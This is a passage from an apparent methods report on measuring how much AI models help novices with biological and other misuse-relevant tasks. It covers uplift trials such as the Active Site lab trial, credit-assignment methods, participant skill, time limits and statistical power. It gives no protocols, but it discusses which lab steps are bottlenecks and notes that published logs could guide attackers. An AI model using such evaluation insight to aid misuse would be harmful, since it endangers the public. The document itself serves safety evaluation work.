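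Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a fall of about a quarter. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the comparison of four people with five, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on treating five tasks as a sample of all similar tasks. For the three core tasks together, the analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the analysis also uses results from individual tasks, and the AI arm did better on most of them.

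### Progress through 22 steps

When few people finish a task, final success rates can miss a lot of partial progress. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks, all except pipetting, into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning.

The AI arm led on 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps aren't independent. People had to complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist, and the same people attempted all four tasks. If the steps were instead 22 separate coin tosses, the AI arm would lead on at least 21 of them about once in 180,000 trials. The researchers also ran an analysis that counts only the furthest step each person reached in a task. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further, which is encouraging evidence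 of an effect but much weaker than the 21-of-22 count suggests.

The count also depends on how researchers define the steps and set the thresholds. Active Site's summary of the trial gives 16 of 17 steps. For virus production, the researchers had preregistered a milestone that required more than 25% efficiency on one measure. Nearly the same share of each arm reached it, 13.0% of the AI arm and 13.2% of the internet arm. The list of 22 steps used a 5% threshold for the same measure, and the AI arm led on that step. Either threshold is reasonable, but only the 25% threshold was in the registered plan.

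Speed at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the cloning task, people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the controls, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

### One random draw for three companies' models

As in any pooled-access arm, participants chose which models to use, so random assignment allows a comparison of the arms but doesn't isolate the effect of one company's model. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%, but these percentages don't measure how much each company's models contributed to the results.

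Two features of this trial would further distort a comparison between companies. GPT-5 arrived with just over two weeks left, so it could help only with work that people hadn't yet finished. The exported Claude data didn't include files, so the researchers couldn't count the images people sent to Claude, and any comparison of image use between companies would have to leave Claude out.

The amount of use doesn't settle the question either. In cell culture, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra token use, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take the lack of a clear relationship as evidence that more use doesn't simply bring more success, but the evidence is weak because the interval includes almost a tripling of the odds.

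### Bottlenecks

Even a perfect count of messages would be a poor guide to credit, because steps differ in how much they limit the final result. Suppose a task consists of preparation, design and assembly. Of those who attempt each step, 90% succeed at preparation, 20% at design and 80% at assembly. The overall success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.144$$

or 14.4%. If the tested model M raises success at design to 60%, the overall rate triples:

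$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.432$$

Making preparation perfect instead would raise the overall rate only to 16%. Yet people might send M 70% of their messages during preparation, when they have a lot to read about, and only a few during design, where the outcome depends on one decision. Dividing credit by message count would give most of it to M's help with preparation, even though that help had little effect on the overall rate.

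M may help with more than one step. Suppose preparation succeeds 80% of the time without M and 90% with it, while design goes from 20% to 60% as before. Overall success then rises from 12.8% to 43.2%. The help with design adds 25.6 percentage points if researchers count it before the help with preparation, and 28.8 if they count it after. Ratios don't depend on the order. The help with preparation multiplies overall success by 1.125, and the help with design multiplies it by 3.

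Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the overall rate only if each rate covers people who completed the earlier steps. Active Site explains the low completion rate in its trial as the product of the success rates on the three core tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 2% for the AI arm and 1% for the internet arm, but 5.2% and 6.6% of people finished. People who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others. The rate for virus production also reflects the difficulty of cell culture, because nobody could attempt it without first keeping cells alive. An analyst who multiplied separate rates in a misuse study would therefore probably underestimate the danger.

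### Steps that only survivors reach

The bottleneck calculation also assumes that people who pass the design step only with M's help are as good at assembly as those who would pass it without M. Of 100 people, 18 would reach assembly without M and 54 with it. If the extra 36 are less able and only half of them succeed at assembly, overall success rises to 32.4% instead of 43.2%.

The success rate at assembly would then fall from 80% to 60%. Someone who compared only the people who reached that step might conclude that M gives bad advice about assembly, when it only helped weaker participants get that far. Random assignment balances the arms at the start of a trial but doesn't keep them balanced among the participants who reach later steps. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. People chose which tasks to attempt and had to complete some before others, so the study can't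 cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from these other influences.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the success rate over all participants in each arm. In the example, 14.4% complete assembly without M and 32.4% with it. This compares the arms fairly, but it combines M's effects at every step up to that point.

Romero-Severson and colleagues favour a segmented design, in which people who fail one step can still attempt the next. In their pilot, four of five controls and all five people with AI passed the first day. One of those four controls and three of the five people with AI passed the second day. All four of these people passed the third day, so both groups had a 100% success rate, but the control group's rate was based on one person. Giving everyone a suitable starting sample on the third day would have provided ten results instead of four.

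Segmentation measures how people do at a step that many of them would never have reached, so multiplying the segment rates can again give the wrong overall rate. A study could first let everyone work from start to finish, then give those who got stuck a fresh start at the next step and record the two sets of results separately.

### A correction from the notebooks

How researchers code a step can change which step looks like the bottleneck. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis of the trial's cloning task by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

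In the AI arm, many of the people who asked for materials requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The original coding still suggested that nearly everyone who asked had chosen correctly, so Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI arm, cloning task | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
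| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not coded | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate of those on the right path | 21% | 41% |

In the recoded figures, about half of those who asked for materials had gone wrong before the practical work, often after incorrect advice. In the original figures, most people knew what to do and failed at the bench, which would suggest that a chatbot couldn't have helped them much. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might show more uplift.

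The 41% is probably too high, because it would include someone who chose correctly at first, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%. Their counts also cover only the AI arm, so they show where people with AI failed but not what AI added. The controls may have chosen wrongly just as often.

Corrections like this take a lot of work. In discussing lessons from the trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks how anyone can go through hundreds of pages and notice where the models gave wrong advice. The trial had already cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

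### Four ways to assign credit

Researchers who want to know how much M contributed to a step, when participants also had other models and tools, have four main methods.

| Method | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution coding | Which source supplied the answer a person used | The log is complete and graders can recognise the source |
| Replay | Whether an outside model would have answered as well | The person would have asked the same question and used the answer in the same way |
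| Randomising access at each step | M's effect on people who reach that step | Help from M doesn't carry over between steps |
| Mediation analysis | How much of M's total effect passes through a given step | Nothing unmeasured affects both that step and final success |

In **contribution coding**, graders read the log of one step and label the source of each answer that went into the work, which could be M, an outside model, a web page or the participant's own knowledge. The graders shouldn't see the models' names or know whether the participant succeeded, because someone who knows that an attempt failed may look harder for bad advice. Scoring plans stage by stage, as Amazon's graders did, shows where people did well but not where their ideas came from.

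*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends writing down the labelling rules and checking the labels against human judgements on a separate set of logs. It also warns that causal estimates can be biased unless researchers attend to both missed cases and false alarms. For example, if M supplied the answer in 30 of 100 steps, graders who recognise 80% of those cases (24) but wrongly credit M in 20% of the other 70 (14) will report 38.

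Even perfect labels can't show whether M was necessary, because a participant may have copied M's answer when a web search would have produced the same one a few minutes later. Participants aren't reliable judges of this either. During the Active Site trial, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped.

In a replay, researchers take a prompt that a participant sent to model M, send it to outside model N, and have graders compare the two replies without knowing which model wrote which. If N's reply would have been good enough, the participant may not have needed M. A replay takes few resources, and researchers can repeat it with every new model.

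Replay is most convincing for the first question of a conversation. Suppose M recommended one method and the participant asked six more questions about it. If N would have recommended another method, the participant would have asked different questions, so N's replies to the six in the log are weak evidence of how well N would have done. The researchers could have another model play the participant from that point, but the result would depend on how well that model imitated a novice.

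Judging N's contribution from even a single question can be misleading. If N had answered wrongly, the person might have found the right answer with a search engine. A better answer might also have been less useful. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, participants complained that o1's replies were so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

Researchers should replay the participants' own wording, mistakes included. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than the 2026 models do, so correcting the wording would overstate the older models' performance. N's score when it attempts the whole task alone is also not a safe estimate of what a novice would have achieved with it, since the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues often outscored the novices who used them. Replay works best for a self-contained step with a checkable answer,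 such as the choice of DNA pieces in the cloning task.

**Randomising access at each step.** When a participant reaches a step, researchers randomly assign them to work with or without M until the step is over. N and the other tools stay available throughout. The people with and without M are then similar on average, even though only those who completed the earlier steps get this far. The difference in their success rates is M's effect at that step. Researchers could also randomise which company's model each participant gets, which would answer the question that the Active Site trial couldn't.

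Participants remember what they learn, so if they used M to understand the whole project during preparation, removing it for the design step may make little difference, and the study would underestimate how much M helps with design. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing each step only when a participant reaches it. That would have been hard in the Active Site trial, where participants worked on several tasks in parallel and could have asked about one task while they had access to M for another.

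The answer also applies only to the people who reached the step in that study. If half of the participants have M during preparation, the mix of people who reach the design step differs from the mix that would reach it if everyone had M.

**Mediation analysis.** Instead of controlling access at each step, researchers can take an ordinary two-arm trial and estimate how much of M's effect came through one step, called the mediator. Let Z be the result of that step, and let 1 and 0 stand for having M and not having it. Then Y(1, Z(0)) is the outcome for someone who has M but whose result at the key step is what it would have been without M. The total effect divides into two parts:

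$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,Z(1))]-E[Y(1,Z(0))]}_{\text{through the step}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,Z(0))]-E[Y(0,Z(0))]}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

The invented figures below show how the calculation works.

| | Without M | With M |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the key step | 20% | 60% |
| Final success among those who complete it | 40% | 50% |
| Final success among those who don't | 5% | 5% |
| Overall success | 12% | 32% |

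M adds 20 percentage points in all. To find how much of this came through the key step, researchers apply the final success rates seen with M to the 20% completion rate seen without it. This gives 0.2 × 50% plus 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. The step therefore accounts for 18 points (32 minus 14), and other routes account for the remaining 2.

Researchers have to calculate that 14% because they can't observe it: nobody can have M and also get the result at the key step that they would have had without it. The calculation is right only if people in the same arm who do and don't complete the step are otherwise alike, after researchers adjust for traits measured before the trial. Persistent people may be more likely both to complete the key step and to succeed later, which would exaggerate the step's importance. In the Active Site trial, a one-standard-deviation higher score on a non-verbal reasoning test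 was associated with nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture. Researchers can adjust for a test score, but they will rarely have measured every trait that affects both the key step and later success.

Another problem arises if M changes something else that affects both the key step and the final result. For example, M might save people time early on, leaving them more time for later steps. The standard calculation then can't separate the two parts of M's effect, even if researchers recorded everyone's time.

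Step-by-step randomisation is the only one of these methods that relies mainly on the study's design; the others rely more on judgements about what people would have done. Coding and replay can still help find the few steps where randomising access would be worth the effort, and a mediation analysis is more believable if its results agree with theirs.

### Who can see the logs

Other researchers could check these judgements if they had the logs, but logs from a misuse study are dangerous to share. A successful participant's transcript may contain the right questions and the best answers in a useful order, and contribution coding adds to the danger by marking which answers worked. An attacker can learn which step most needs outside help even from a table of success rates, so researchers may have to publish the steps under general names.

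Logs also contain personal information. Hong and colleagues recorded searches, chats, application use and screen time, and gave participants pseudonyms. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, because people may mention an employer or an illness in a prompt. Participants used study devices only during study hours, which should have kept much of their private life out of the logs. Consent forms should say whether outsiders may read the transcripts later.

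Replay can mean sending participants' words and hazardous questions to another AI company, which might store them. The company's model might also refuse to answer the questions. Running an open-weight model on the researchers' own computers avoids the storage risk and may reduce refusals.

One compromise is to publish a table with a row for each person and step, giving the time taken, the tools used and whether the person succeeded, but none of the text. This would let outsiders repeat the statistical analysis without seeing anything dangerous. But it wouldn't have let them correct the cloning results. A table of the original codes would have shown 56 people choosing the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found the mistake only because they could read the notebooks.

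## Participants' skill, training and time

The result of a trial depends on who takes part, what they learn beforehand and how long they have, as well as on the toolkit. A researcher who sees in the logs that a participant followed bad advice from a model can't tell whether someone else would have done the same. A person who knew more biology might have spotted the mistake, and one with more practice with chatbots might have asked again in different words. The same participant might also have recovered with another day to work.

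### Subject expertise, AI skill and tool skill

Subject expertise is knowledge of the task's field, such as biology or hacking. Skill with AI covers how clearly participants write prompts, how much background they give a model and how often they notice a wrong answer. Skill with a particular tool is narrower, and includes knowing how to attach a file and which jobs a coding agent tends to get wrong.

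People can have one of these skills without the others. Some of the biology novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. Of these, 93% had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor they mainly used in the trial.

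Skill is a confound when it differs between groups for reasons other than the tested model. Random assignment prevents this on average, but in a trial with five people per arm, one unusually able participant can change an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. Random assignment within a trial also doesn't prevent skill differences between trials. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring skill before the trial and balancing it between the arms, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested for AI skill.

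In other cases, skill is part of the effect that the trial should measure. If a developer wants to know how much a model will help novices, the estimate should include the effects of the novices' vague prompts and of anything they learn from the model. Someone who spends a week asking it to explain laboratory terms will know more biology afterward, so adjusting for knowledge at the end of the trial would remove part of the uplift.

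It is harder to establish whether skill changes the size of the uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the more difficult tasks. The effect of AI didn't vary significantly with earlier experience of AI (p = 0.12) or of biology (p = 0.27). But the trial admitted only people with little laboratory experience, so it provides almost no evidence about experts, and with 153 participants it could detect only large differences between subgroups.

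### What people can do now and after practice

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often confuse two questions. An uplift study usually measures how well people can use AI for a task now. For safety, people often want to know how well users would do with the same model a few years after its release, once they are much better at using AI.

Suppose that a model adds 5 percentage points for people with little practice at using AI and 40 for practised users. If 20% of the relevant population is practised, the average uplift is

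$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 40 = 12$$

or 12 points. If 80% is practised, it is 33 points, although neither the model nor its effect on either group has changed. A developer could correctly report an uplift of 12 points at release and still be badly wrong about the model's eventual effect.

Today's users seem to have a lot to learn about working with AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often outscored the novices who used them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with AI never uploaded an image, although everyone had received four hours of AI training that covered image tools. The researchers suggest that using AI effectively may take more prompting skill than their participants had.

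However, better prompting might not have made much difference to the laboratory work. People who uploaded more images weren't more successful at cell culture, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A novice may learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it than from asking a model a well-worded question. Practice at prompting may also matter less with newer models, which work better with poor prompts.

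Researchers can come closer to measuring the later effect by recruiting practised users, training participants or running the trial long enough for them to learn. If they do none of these, their estimate applies to people with the participants' level of skill at the time of the trial, and they should say so.

### The STREAM advice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them.

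Most of these interviewees thought participants should have AI training or experience if the study aims to find out the most a model could do. Untrained people may not know, for example, that they can send a chatbot a photograph of a failed experiment. But training only the treatment arm can bias the result, because the course may teach its members some chemistry or biology, or draw their attention to something the controls miss. McCaslin and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training both arms.

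Many interviewees said that participants with access to AI use it less than researchers expect. Some had seen participants rely on the model and forget that they could search the web. Several programmers in METR's trial also said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, although Becker and colleagues found no clear link between this and how much AI slowed them down. Urging participants to use the model to prevent underuse therefore risks causing overuse. It also changes what the trial measures, since nobody would be urging an attacker to use the model.

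The interface also affects how much people use a model. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to remove anything in the study environment that makes AI tools awkward to use, and to test any custom interface before the trial. They want reports to state what training participants received, how much AI experience they already had, which models and extra tools they could use, and which safeguards were in place.

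### Training one arm, both arms or using experts

Training participants in both arms matters more when the control arm can use AI. The hypothetical success rates below are for trials in which the treatment arm has everything the control arm has, plus the tested model M.

| Who attends the AI course | Controls have web search | Controls have web search and outside model N |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% against 20%: 15 points | 38% against 30%: 8 points |
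| Treatment arm only | 50% against 20%: 30 points | 55% against 30%: 25 points |
| Both arms | 50% against 22%: 28 points | 55% against 42%: 13 points |

Controls who have only web search can't use what the course teaches about AI. The course raises their success rate by 2 points, perhaps because its examples contain some biology, so leaving them out of it makes little difference to the result. Controls with N benefit a great deal from the course, and leaving them out of it nearly doubles the apparent uplift of M, from 13 points to 25. Most of that increase comes from teaching people skills that they could have used with N.

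An exception is training that applies only to M, such as a tutorial the developer will publish with it. Users will get this training too, so the treatment arm can have it while the controls spend the same time practising with their own tools. Otherwise, the controls would start the task less prepared.

Researchers can also recruit experts to operate the model, as Anthropic did when it paired biologists with people skilled in using language models. This estimates how much the model helps well-prepared attackers now and gives a rough idea of what others might manage later. However, participants in the control group also need partners. Suppose 65% of pairs succeed with M, 35% of pairs succeed without it, and 20% of people succeed alone without it. M adds 30 percentage points for pairs. Comparing pairs who have M with people working alone would give 45 points, because that difference includes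 the partner's help.

Expert operators' results are a poor guide to what novices can do today. Experts may know how to break a problem into parts or recognise a false answer, and those abilities could account for most of their success. A study that needs estimates for both groups could run a separate comparison for each.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran into several of these problems. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that its researchers had been testing how GPT-4o could help people with laboratory tasks since July 2024. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video, speech and text, because the researchers thought beginners might prefer to see and hear instructions.

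Most participants at Los Alamos found the live video and voice distracting and relied on the text instead. Some disliked the voice or complained that the AI interrupted them with too many questions, and others struggled to point the camera at their work. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that live video could help participants get advice on their laboratory work, which seems plausible for a polished product.

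For the pilot, the researchers switched to text and OpenAI's o1, with a "deep research" mode. The switch seemed to stop the model from describing buttons that didn't exist, although its long replies slowed people down. Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. Five used only the internet, and five also used o1. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. They worked separately and could try twice.

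| Result | Internet | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text says that only one control participant finished on the second attempt, but its table of individual results has two, which matches the total of three.)

The AI arm led by 40 percentage points on the first attempt, but if o1 had no effect, chance would produce a lead this large about a quarter of the time. The lead fell to 20 points after a second attempt, because two more controls finished and only one more person with AI did. With so few people, this drop could also be chance, but it fits with o1 mainly helping people finish sooner.

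The results also reflect help from experts. When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The AI arm therefore tested o1 as used by participants with some expert help. The control group also received help, and the researchers warn against treating its success rate as what novices could do unaided.

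Because the controls did so well, the researchers recommend making future tasks harder, for instance by shortening the time limit. That would leave more room for a difference to appear, but the size of the difference would depend partly on a limit the researchers chose for that purpose.

### Why extra tools can slow people down

An extra tool can lower people's performance because they often can't tell whether it will help until they have spent time on it, and they may misjudge it even then.

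In a METR study, Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks in software projects the programmers had worked on for about five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and when AI was allowed, the programmers could use it as much or as little as they liked. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

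In the screen recordings the researchers labelled, programmers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but this saved less time than using AI added. These programmers already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The result applies to tools from early 2025, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and not to the much better agents programmers use now.

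Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain why AI slowed programmers down in METR's trial. METR gave everyone basic training, and AI slowed people by a similar amount whether or not they had used Cursor before. Leaving out each person's first few tasks with AI, up to eight of them, also made little difference. The only sign that experience helped came from one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use, who was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second programmer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Including this person brings the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed to about zero.

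Data from two people can't establish whether practice with AI helps. Even a clear advantage among practised users would be ambiguous, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The gap between their speeds with and without AI would then grow even if they had not become any faster with it.

A simple model shows why time spent learning matters. Suppose that people who are still working on a task always have the same hourly completion rate, h. The share who have finished after t hours is then

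$$1 - e^{-ht}$$

Now suppose that an extra tool raises the rate from h₀ to h₁ after L hours of learning, during which nobody makes progress on the task. In a trial of T hours, the tool improves the success rate only if

$$h_1(T-L) > h_0T$$

If h₀ is 0.1, h₁ is 0.15 and learning takes three hours, the tool reduces success in a six-hour trial from 45% to 36%. In a 12-hour trial, it raises success from 70% to 74%. Success rates with and without the tool are equal at nine hours, so a six-hour trial would make a tool that helps in longer trials look harmful.

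Testers with several models lose more time copying questions between models or deciding which answer to trust. If this takes a fifth of their time, the extra models must help them complete tasks a quarter faster in the remaining time to break even. A pooled-access arm may therefore do worse than an arm with one good model in a short trial, even if it would do better over a month.

Researchers can let participants learn the tools before the timed task begins. This is reasonable if the expected attackers would have time to prepare, but it leaves out the learning time that would slow down attackers in a hurry. Either way, a report should give preparation time and task time separately.

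### Participants who won't work without AI

When METR repeated its trial, participants' practice with AI tools had created a different problem. The new trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Many of the programmers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger.

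The main reason is that some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one person finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

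Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on ordinary tasks and 60% on tasks that suit it, and a programmer's work is split equally between the two. AI then saves 35% overall. If programmers keep half of the tasks that suit AI out of a trial, the measured saving will be only about 27%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses differences between tasks and between programmers to explore how much of the speedup METR might have missed. METR's data give an overall estimate of a 6% speedup, which rises to 20% after adjusting for the selection of both tasks and programmers, although the analysis deliberately uses values that favour a large speedup.

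METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, which people might be more willing to complete. It could also set the tasks itself, as misuse trials already do, so that participants can't hold any back. But people could still refuse to join. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which may have removed some of the keenest AI users before it began. After that, 12 people in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm dropped out or missed too many sessions, so a ban on AI doesn't seem to have driven participants away.

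Letting the control group use public models would remove much of the problem, because nobody would have to give up AI altogether. If the control group can't use them, researchers should report how many people declined to take part after hearing about the ban, and whether more people dropped out of one arm than the other.

Fixing the task also has a drawback, because people who are used to AI may choose different work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking both how much time AI saved them and how much more value they created with it. Someone might use AI to build a tool they would never have built by hand, and comparing the time taken with and without AI would overstate their gain. Similarly, an attacker with a new model might choose a different route to the same harm, and a trial that prescribes the route would miss this.

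### How the time limit changes the result

The difference in success rates also depends on when researchers stop the trial. In the table below, M doubles the hourly completion rate on both tasks, from 0.1 to 0.2 on the easier one and from 0.01 to 0.02 on the harder one.

| Time limit | Easier task without M | Easier task with M | Difference | Harder task without M | Harder task with M | Difference |
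|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 39% | 63% | 24 points | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 15 hours | 78% | 95% | 17 points | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| 30 hours | 95% | 100% | 5 points | 26% | 45% | 19 points |

M always doubles the speed at which people finish, but its uplift on the easier task falls from 24 percentage points after 5 hours to 5 points after 30, because nearly everybody in both arms has finished by then. On the harder task, few people in either arm finish during a short trial, so the uplift grows with time. A developer who wanted a low uplift figure could therefore allow plenty of time for an easy task or very little for a hard one.

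Researchers should therefore report the share of each arm that has finished at every point in the trial, as well as the final success rates. They can summarise the two curves by the average time people took, counting anyone who didn't finish as having used all the available time. On the easier task, with a limit of 30 hours, the average is 9.5 hours without M and 5.0 with it. The curves clearly show this saving of 4.5 hours, which barely shows in the final success rates.

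The curves also help distinguish a model that saves time from one that lets people do something they couldn't do before. If the control arm eventually catches up, M mainly saved time, which may still matter if attackers give up easily or are more likely to be discovered the longer they work. If both curves level off and a gap remains, some people probably needed M to succeed. In the Active Site trial, people with AI finished cell culture sooner on average and were still ahead at the end, but we don't know whether the controls would have caught up in a longer trial.

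Having participants work on several tasks in parallel can distort the curves. Participants in the Active Site trial did this, so the number of days until they finished a task doesn't show how many hours they spent on it. The way researchers count people who leave early can also distort the curves. If people leave because they are stuck, excluding them makes the task look easier than it was. The Active Site researchers counted them as not having finished, which avoids this problem but may underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

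For work that people can keep revising, such as a written plan, researchers can score the current version at fixed intervals. The study by Zhang and colleagues did this with half-hourly answers. On the long virology task, the scores of participants using models fell slightly over time, so more time doesn't always improve the result. Researchers should choose the main time limit before the trial, based on how long they expect attackers to keep trying. They should also publish the scores at other times for readers who expect attackers to spend more or less time.

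## How many participants the more complex designs need

If too few people take part in a trial, researchers can't distinguish a real uplift from chance variation between groups, even if the participants, tools and time limit are right. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Adding arms, or giving the control group better tools, usually reduces power unless researchers recruit more people.

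### The formula for two success rates

Let p₁ be the success rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the arm with the tested model M. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

- α is the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the test reports an uplift when there is none. Researchers usually accept 5%.
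- β is the chance of missing a real effect, so 1 − β is the power.
- The z terms convert these probabilities into distances on the normal curve. They are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and 1.282 for 90% power.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either success or failure. It is largest when half of people succeed.
- The denominator is the square of the uplift, so detecting an uplift half as large takes about four times as many people.

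Medical researchers use the same formula. In *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, the formula gave a required sample size of about 230 patients per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20% with 80% power.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the planning rates for the Active Site laboratory trial. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the three core tasks. With 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, the calculation is

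$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.153+0.241)}{0.216^2} \approx 72$$

The researchers planned for 75 participants per arm. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, has a slightly different formula that gives 75 by using the average of the two rates in part of the calculation. A two-sided test, which also looks for harm to performance, would need about 89 per arm. The team aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

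### What happened to the planned power

The success rates assumed in planning were far too high. Simulations based on pilot work had suggested that 58.5% of the internet arm and 85.5% of the AI arm would succeed at molecular cloning, but fewer than a fifth of either arm did. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks.

Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with so few successes in the internet arm, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The success rates assumed in the plan correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.9, so the trial's power to detect roughly the expected relative effect fell from 90% to 73%. An odds ratio of 3 would raise the success rate from 6.6% with the internet alone to about 17%, which is half the percentage-point gain assumed in the plan.

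Experts and experienced forecasters had been more cautious, predicting rates of 12% in one arm and 27% in the other. Detecting that difference would have required about 115 people per arm, but even these predictions were too optimistic. Researchers would need about 350 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power.

The researchers also had to change their statistical test because there were only nine successes. They had registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly with so few, and they switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew who was in which arm. That was the right choice, although the exact test tends to be conservative, which reduces its power.

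Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. A small pilot wouldn't have helped much. If two of ten participants succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

### More comparisons and better-equipped controls

If researchers compare three toolkits with one control condition, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as about 14%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each comparison uses a 1.67% threshold. This raises the first z term from 1.645 to 2.128, and the trial needs about 98 people in each of its four arms.

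| Design | Success rates compared | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms | 18.8% and 40.4% | 72 | 144 |
| Four arms, three corrected comparisons | 18.8% and 40.4% | 98 | 392 |
| Two arms, controls with open-weight models | 33% and 40.4% | 720 | 1,440 |
| Four arms, three corrected comparisons, controls with open-weight models | 33% and 40.4% | 980 | 3,920 |

A stronger control group increases the number of participants needed far more than the correction does. If open-weight models raise the control rate to 33% and the rate with M is still 40.4%, the uplift falls to about a third of its former size, and the trial needs ten times as many people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discuss ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, so 1,440 is possible for a short online task. But the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or more than $12,000 per participant, and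 at that rate a trial with 1,440 people would cost about $18 million.

Researchers disagree about correcting for multiple measures. Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction in their Amazon study, which graded several measures at every stage of a plan. Vaccaro and colleagues object that strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report results both with and without them. Correction would reduce the power of a trial with 72 people per arm from 90% on a single measure to 79% on each of three measures, or to about 50% on each of 30.

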